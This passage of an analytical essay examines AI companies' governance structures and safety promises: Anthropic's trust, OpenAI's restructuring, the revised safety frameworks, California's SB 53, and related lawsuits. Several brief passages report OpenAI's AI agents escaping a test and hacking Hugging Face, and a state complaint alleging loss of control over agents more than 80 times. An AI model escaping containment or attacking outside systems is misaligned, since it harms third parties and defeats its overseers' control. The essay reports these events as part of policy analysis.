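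The preparations for the public offering changed who holds this power. Anthropic planned to give employees votes that could break ties on some corporate matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

This protects the trust better from outside investors but less well from the people who run the company. The founders have a financial interest in its decisions, since each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Employees own shares too, but requiring their agreement is still a real check, because the founders would have to persuade the staff, some of whom work on safety and know whether the trustees are right.

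Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter studied the only three companies they knew of that had given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried thinks it is better if others can dismiss these guardians. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) described their argument in June, before Anthropic published the new share classes.

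When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, against Unilever's wishes. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

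Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the board's decision. The boycott can't explain all of that, because part of the fall came in January 2022, when investors disliked Unilever's attempt to buy a large consumer health business. For AI, it matters more that the guardians blocked a plan but the parent company eventually got its way.

Fried concluded that guardians who know they can be removed will push a company towards its mission without provoking a revolt. This is plausible for everyday disagreements. But a trust that backs down whenever the founders and staff strongly object can't stop a very profitable release they all want, which is when the public would need it most. Fried and the trust's critics largely agree about how the trust works, but disagree about whether a stronger guardian would survive.

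There is no public record of the trust removing a director or blocking a plan at Anthropic. Now that the company is publicly listed, outsiders would learn of a removal, because American public companies must report a director's departure within four business days. They probably wouldn't learn that a trustee had privately objected to a release, or that Anthropic had changed its plans as a result.

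### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, with the nonprofit's directors in charge of both. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving almost no details.

Legally, nobody could overrule the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power. Many employees stood to lose money too, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

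People often describe this as a safety board losing to commercial interests. That may be partly right, but it isn't clear that the directors were trying to stop a profitable plan. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust in Altman and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI never published the full report, and its new board had commissioned it, so the summary deserves some caution. (Former directors gave their own account in court in 2026.)

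The episode is much better evidence about power than about motives. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they didn't control the staff or the computers. Fried argued that they achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Some of those researchers might have left anyway. Still, Anthropic's trustees must know that a company with few employees left could do very little for its mission, whatever the charter allows. Anthropic's Class E shares give its staff a formal and more limited version of the power that OpenAI's employees used when they threatened to resign.

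### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business outside the nonprofit's control. Investors wanted a simpler corporate structure. SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion, but could reduce that by $10 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure in time.

A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control of the company. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and initially owned about 26% of it, while Microsoft owned about 27%.

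This is probably the clearest example at any frontier developer of a legal mission changing a commercially attractive plan. But the pressure came from public officials rather than the directors who were supposed to guard the mission. OpenAI also got much of what it wanted, including an end to the old limits on investors' returns.

In a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which would let them weigh safety and security against profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, but Fried thought this mattered little as long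 as the committee kept its veto.

The weak point of these powers is that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so most of them would have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was an exception when the restructuring took effect, because he sat on the foundation's board but could only observe the company's board meetings. Fried also said that Altman had selected the current board himself.

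The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack, because it has more to spend on charity if OpenAI's value rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI is worth $800 billion, the foundation owns a quarter of it, and stopping a release would reduce the company's value by 5%. The foundation would lose $10 billion that it could have spent on causes such as curing diseases, so its directors could sincerely believe that approving the release was the charitable choice.

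Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask OpenAI to delay releases until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing how many releases the committee delayed each year, without naming the models.

The agreement might not last either. Fried said that if the structure made a public offering difficult, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so the agreement has not yet faced that pressure from investors.

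Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by enriching itself and its investors. In May 2026 a federal jury rejected the suit because he had brought it too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

A company may drift away from its mission over several years through steps that each look reasonable, so a plaintiff who waits until the drift is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. Musk owned a competing AI company, which gave him a commercial reason to sue. An attorney general has less of a conflict of interest, but has limited staff and must choose between AI companies and many other matters.

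### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable body to protect a mission. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a little over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60% of the votes at Meta. Musk controls SpaceX, and with it xAI. At Alibaba, in China, a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the directors. Like the founders' control of the American companies, this protects insiders from shareholders without giving the public a role.

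A controlling founder can resist investors. Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality since 2020, and Zuckerberg kept spending even when the share price fell by nearly two thirds in 2022. He could presumably accept losses of that size for safety. But nothing requires him to, and nobody could make him stop a dangerous project he believed in.

Meta's directors also aren't supposed to act for everyone the company affects. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that they should have considered the damage Meta's products did to its shareholders' other investments, because their duty was to promote Meta's own value. The court didn't require them to count this damage even though many shareholders own a little of almost every large company and would have borne it themselves.

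Google has tried weaker forms of oversight, with poor results. When it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed who was on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. In 2019 Google also announced an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to some of its members.

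Meta's Oversight Board is a more encouraging example. It has its own trust fund and publishes its decisions, many of which have overturned Meta's choices about whether to remove a post, so outsiders can see how often it disagrees with the company. But reinstating a post costs Meta almost nothing, and the board has no power over whether Meta trains or releases an AI model. A similar body with access to safety tests and the power to delay a model would face much stronger resistance, but its record would be much easier to judge than that of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee.

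### Has any of these structures stopped a profitable plan?

| Structure | Strongest power | Known case of stopping a profitable plan | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Lets directors put safety ahead of profit | None at a frontier developer | Only if the directors explained their decision or a shareholder sued |
| Anthropic's trust | Removes and replaces four of seven directors | None | Yes for a removal, probably not for private advice |
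| Anthropic's founders' share | Outvotes all other shareholders on general matters | None | Yes, if the matter reached a shareholder vote |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | Dismissed the chief executive | Unclear, and the dismissal lasted five days | Yes for the dismissal, only partly for the reasons |
| State attorneys general | Enforce a charity's purpose | In part, when OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 | Yes for the outcome, only partly for the negotiations |
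| OpenAI's safety committee | Stops a release | None known | No, unless it chose to publish |
| Founder control at Google, Meta and SpaceX | Protects the founder from investors | None that depended on these votes | Often not, because the founder need not explain |

The lack of known vetoes is only weak evidence that the guardians are useless. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the trust or the committee to object, and if so, a strong guardian would rarely need to act. Someone with access to internal records could check this by looking for plans that managers changed after a guardian asked about them. Outsiders without those records should treat the structures mainly as evidence that a company has made responsible decisions legally easier, and give it little credit for decisions they can't see.

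None of these bodies is accountable to people outside the companies. On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits turned to the courts, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026).

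The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which apply regardless of a company's charter. Private plaintiffs must usually show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's highest court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as such a loss. The nonprofits still have to persuade a judge that building a more capable model is an unfair business practice and that a court rather than a legislature should stop it, which looks difficult.

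If the plaintiffs succeeded, the order would bind all five companies, so none would lose ground to the other four by complying. Under hypothesis (b), that companies would be more careful if competition allowed it, some executives might privately welcome such an order, although it would not bind Chinese developers. As a side effect, the suit gives executives' lawyers a reason to advise against warning that AI could threaten humanity, because the plaintiffs cite such warnings from the companies' own leaders.

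## Whether companies keep their safety promises

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee deliberate in private, but the companies have also made public promises. Researchers can list these promises and look for evidence that the companies kept them. However, most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves, and a company can usually rewrite a promise before keeping it would require a sacrifice.

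### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in 2024, but xAI and the Chinese developers never did. The signatories promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

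Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 items, and the whole team settled the rest.

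OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each had 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 52%.

One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to steal model weights. The researchers gave a company 1 if they found a public document from the company showing that it had such a programme, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic scored 1 because its published security standard mentions one. Google scored 0, although a company of its size almost certainly watches for theft by its own staff.

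The score therefore measures what companies disclosed more than what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and scored zero on each. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it fair to judge public promises by public evidence.

This matters most for the worst result, on securing model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The detailed tables give the software company Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten zeros.) Companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about their defences, because a description might help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

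The scoring can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, several of them because they make neither. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. Companies also tend to judge their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public information.

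All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented sharing non-public information with the government, and no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology and its limits. This is roughly what we would expect under hypothesis (c), that companies act responsibly only where it pays. But a sincere company whose communications staff are short of time might also start by publishing what customers want to read.

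The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership directly helped some of them earn a point for sharing information on risks, but one point is far too little to explain the gap. The members are also mostly the largest developers, which have more staff to write documents.

None of this shows that the commitments changed anything, because there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. Researchers could create one fairly cheaply by applying the 30 indicators to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and to what the signatories had published before July 2023.

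### Grading the developers

Seven outside experts judged the quality of companies' safety work, as well as how much they disclosed, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine developers. It used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine answered. The experts then gave grades from A to F in up to six areas, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

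| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D | D− |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D− | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F |

The French company Mistral, new to the index, came last with an F. Most changes between editions are too small to mean much, because the panel gained a new expert and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Meta gained from publishing a more detailed safety framework. Google kept its C, but the experts complained that nobody outside its executive leadership clearly has the power to halt a release.

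xAI's fall is harder to dismiss. The experts cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale and removed the clothes from pictures of real people. The institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. However, xAI left the survey unanswered for the first time, so its F reflects silence as well as conduct.

Lack of disclosure probably explains even more of the Chinese companies' results. Z.ai answered the survey, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and none of the three has published a safety framework. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't assume that a company without American-style policy documents was doing nothing. Some experts still found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Z.ai, so DeepSeek's F is better evidence that outsiders know little about its precautions than that it takes none.

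The institute has some stake in the results. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These are only two of the 37 indicators. The more important weakness is that nobody knows whether the grades predict anything. OpenAI scored highest in the index on risk assessment, based on evidence up to early June. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

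One incident can't discredit an index, and a company that tests more will have more tests go wrong. But the institute has now published four editions, so researchers could check whether developers with higher grades later have fewer serious incidents, after allowing for how much each developer tests and how honestly it reports.

AI companies seem to be getting less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Google was close to the average, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were below it. xAI tied for last place with 14. IBM came first with 95 but is not a frontier developer, so a high transparency score is little evidence of how a company handles the greatest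 dangers.

Part of the decline comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses stricter criteria for several indicators and adds xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the image company Midjourney. Stanford CRFM also had to write the reports on six companies itself, including Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that prepares its own report can earn points by disclosing new information, so these six may have lost points by not taking part. But Meta prepared its own report and still lost almost half its score.

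### What became of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

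METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Z.ai and Mistral still had none in the summer of 2026. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that applied to unspecified future models. It then missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

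Eight of the 12 published frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's development, and nine contained conditions for halting its release. xAI's had only the second kind. Stopping development was the most demanding thing the companies had promised, and at most eight of the 20 signatories had written down when they would do it. Even eight may be too high, because METR recorded whether a framework contained such conditions, not how firmly they bound the company. xAI's framework, for example, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

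In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public without a safety report, which it published only some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said that it was keeping them and that the first version had been experimental. The timing matters because a safety report can influence a release only if someone reads it beforehand, but a researcher who scored Google at the end of the year would have found nothing missing.

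### How the companies rewrote their own policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within eight months. All three have since revised their policies, usually adding some protections and weakening others in the same revision.

| Date | Policy | Added or tightened | Loosened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic, first version | Will pause training if safeguards fall behind | – |
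| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Will release a model only if its risk is medium or lower after safeguards | – |
| May 2024 | Google, first version | Will halt work or take other steps if a model reaches a danger threshold before safeguards are ready | – |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic, second version | More precise thresholds, including one for automated AI research | Longest gap between tests rises from three months to six |
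| Feb 2025 | Google, second version | Recommended security level for each threshold | A halt becomes one possible response |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Separate category for AI that improves itself | Persuasion dropped as a tracked danger; safeguards may change if a rival's are weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
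| Sept 2025 | Google, third version | Covers manipulation, misaligned models and more internal use | – |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, third version | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | Promise to pause alone removed |

Some of these changes were probably improvements. The policies of 2023 were first attempts, and a company that finds a test useless should be free to drop it. Judging a company's priorities requires knowing whether it loosened a rule because it had learned something or because the rule was about to cost it money.

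In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights. The change may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but a standard is a weak constraint if the company can narrow it a week before it first applies. In Anthropic's favour, it applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

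**OpenAI's clause about rivals.** The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. Its leaders can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews a model's risks. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power.

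OpenAI reasons that if a careless competitor already offers dangerous help, the same help from OpenAI adds less harm than it would have before, while OpenAI still loses customers by keeping strict safeguards. This argument works better for some dangers than others. If one model already explains how to make a known poison, a second that does so may add little harm, but each model that its developer can't control adds a new danger.

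**Google and Meta.** In 2024 Google said it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a threshold too early. Later versions say only that its response may include a pause. Google also says its protections can work for society only if other developers provide similar ones. This is presumably why METR still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting, while one of the experts behind the Safety Index judged that Google had effectively voided its earlier pledge. Meta's 2025 framework said Meta would stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk. The same expert found that Meta had since backslid on its commitment too.

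**Anthropic's promise to pause.** The most important revision came in February 2026. Anthropic had been the company most clearly committed to pausing even if its rivals didn't, but the third version of its safety policy removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will consider a delay mainly if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

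Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not passed the rules it had hoped its example would encourage. Some safeguards it had set for later models, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Above all, if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

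An expert on the Safety Index panel answered that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others spoke of moving goalposts. Kaplan's claim also looks too strong. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops while others continue still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have argued then that they would overtake it. Since then, competition had intensified, and keeping the promise would have meant giving up more.

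In exchange, Anthropic took on duties that apply regardless of what its competitors do. It publishes regular risk reports, and METR has already reviewed part of one. This helps outsiders, who could previously see little of Anthropic's reasoning. But even an excellent report on a danger doesn't prevent a company from continuing development.

### Would the old promise have applied?

If Anthropic dropped a promise that would never have constrained it, the public lost little from the revision. The revision is much stronger evidence about Anthropic's priorities if the promise would have forced it to stop within months.

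Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, which applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration. In an amendment to its S-1 on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

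The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, and required much stronger security before Anthropic could proceed with a model that dramatically sped up AI research. So the old promise might well have forced a pause in late 2026 or soon afterwards, unless the safeguards were ready. This is uncertain, because the two thresholds differ in wording and only Anthropic knows how far its security had come. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met based on what it expected, rather than waiting for clearer proof. But the declaration also burdened the company far less than it would have a year earlier.

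Researchers could make this kind of comparison systematically. For each major model, they would take the policy in force when training began, list the tests and safeguards it required, and check whether the finished model met those requirements. They would also record every revision to the policy between the start of training and the release. If a company loosened its rules mostly just before releasing models that would have failed the old ones, it was changing its policy to fit its products. Anyone could do much of this with public documents, although the companies would have to supply the dates when training began.

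### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A safety promise can be useful even if it depends on what rivals do. A developer that says "we will be careful as long as you are" could keep its rivals to a safe pace, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided they can check its conduct and would suffer if it stopped being careful.

The companies' actual clauses do this badly. OpenAI's would apply even if the careless company were a small one that didn't care how OpenAI responded. The condition for loosening is also easy to meet when there are many rivals. Suppose a developer has eight competitors, each with an independent 10% chance in any year of releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 57% within one year and 81% within two.

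An expert on the Safety Index panel complained that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every company reserves the right to match the least careful one, that company's standards can gradually become everyone's. The companies could all be careful, or all be careless, without breaking their policies.

The same problem affects their recent support for slowing down. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of this support is conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would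 start or end a pause.

Hypothesis (b), that leaders care about safety but competition limits them, predicts that companies will replace solo promises with joint ones as the race tightens. Hypothesis (c) predicts that they will drop any promise that is about to hurt their business and find a respectable reason for doing so. The revisions fit both of these hypotheses, but they fit hypothesis (a) rather badly, because if customers rewarded caution, companies would have little reason to make their safeguards depend on rivals.

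### How California turned policies into duties

In 2024, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little beyond embarrassment. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (broadly, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and controls internal use of its models.

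The law adds several duties to report:

- **New models.** A developer must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, as the law firm O’Melveny explains.
- **Internal use.** Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use themselves.
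- **Incidents.** Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.
- **Staff.** Developers may not retaliate against employees who report safety risks, and large ones must give them an anonymous channel.

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their safety promises but doesn't stop them from making weak ones. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. The attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. But if the developer first removes the test from its framework and publishes the change, with its reasons, within 30 days, it has probably complied with the law.

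This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the promise to pause, voluntary. The separation may be harmless, because the law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but readers need to know which document a court would enforce.

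The fines are also tiny for these companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A $1 million fine would have little financial effect, but it could matter as a public finding that a company had broken its word.

Since SB 53, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Several developers updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that legal duties at least lead companies to produce the required documents.

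### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance".

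Both readings may be defensible, and that is a problem because a company's own rule doesn't constrain it much if the company can settle what the rule means after the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. He told Fortune (2026) that companies basically only have to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

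The July hack of Hugging Face was much more serious, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it. This is probably because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

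On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. He accused them of violating public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older and broader than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said OpenAI had misled the public. He wants damages and a court order to stop the risky testing.

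OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but some companies can handle the same problem more carefully than others. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he can prove this, pointing to other laboratories' trouble won't be much of a defence.

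The suit is also about disclosure. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company may have legitimate reasons to resist a broad subpoena, and so far the public has mostly heard the state's side. But if the case goes forward, OpenAI may have to hand over internal records showing who knew about the flaws in its test environment and whether anyone proposed delaying the tests until engineers had fixed them. These records would be far better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than any version of its safety policy.

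## Decisions in which caution had a price

Unless Bonta's lawsuit brings out internal records, outsiders have to judge companies by the decisions that became public. The useful ones are those in which caution would have cost the company something, whether or not it paid. Commentators usually discuss these decisions one at a time, and it's easy to ask harder questions about a company one already distrusts. Asking the same five questions about every case makes this harder to do:

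1. **What did caution cost?** The price may be money, time or capability. If the company chose speed, the question is what caution would have cost it.
2. **How large was the price?** This should be the company's likely estimate when it decided, as a share of revenue or a number of weeks.
3. **Did the company gain in another way?** Good publicity, loyal staff and avoided lawsuits all count.
4. **Could the company reverse the decision?** Restraint is weaker evidence if the company can quietly drop it. Haste is worse if nobody can undo the harm.
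5. **Who reports it?** Court records and dated documents deserve more weight than a company's own essay.

The second question matters because a sacrifice can look larger in hindsight than it did at the time. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying that it wanted more safety testing and feared starting a race. Google also kept its own capable chatbot, LaMDA, from general release. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic and Google probably thought they were giving up much less than ChatGPT's success now suggests, since even OpenAI had expected little from it.

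Google's next step is more informative, because its caution weakened as soon as the disadvantages of being cautious became obvious. In December 2022, its executives told staff that a company with Google's reputation had to be more conservative than a startup. A few weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

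Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this term, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

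Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI can assemble legally purchased data on people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, which he thought might one day be vital for national defence, because today's models were too unreliable. He offered to help improve them. Anthropic wanted to keep nearly all of its other military work.

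The government had already threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use emergency powers to force the change. In early March it applied the label and ordered the department to remove Claude within 180 days. Hegseth had also said that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but Anthropic said the formal order covered only contractors' work on defence contracts (Fortune, 2026).

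Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

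Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered the court likely to agree because it had reversed similar rulings before. Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused. But if the ruling for the Pentagon stands, the next company that wants to keep such limits will know that refusing can lose it far more than one contract.

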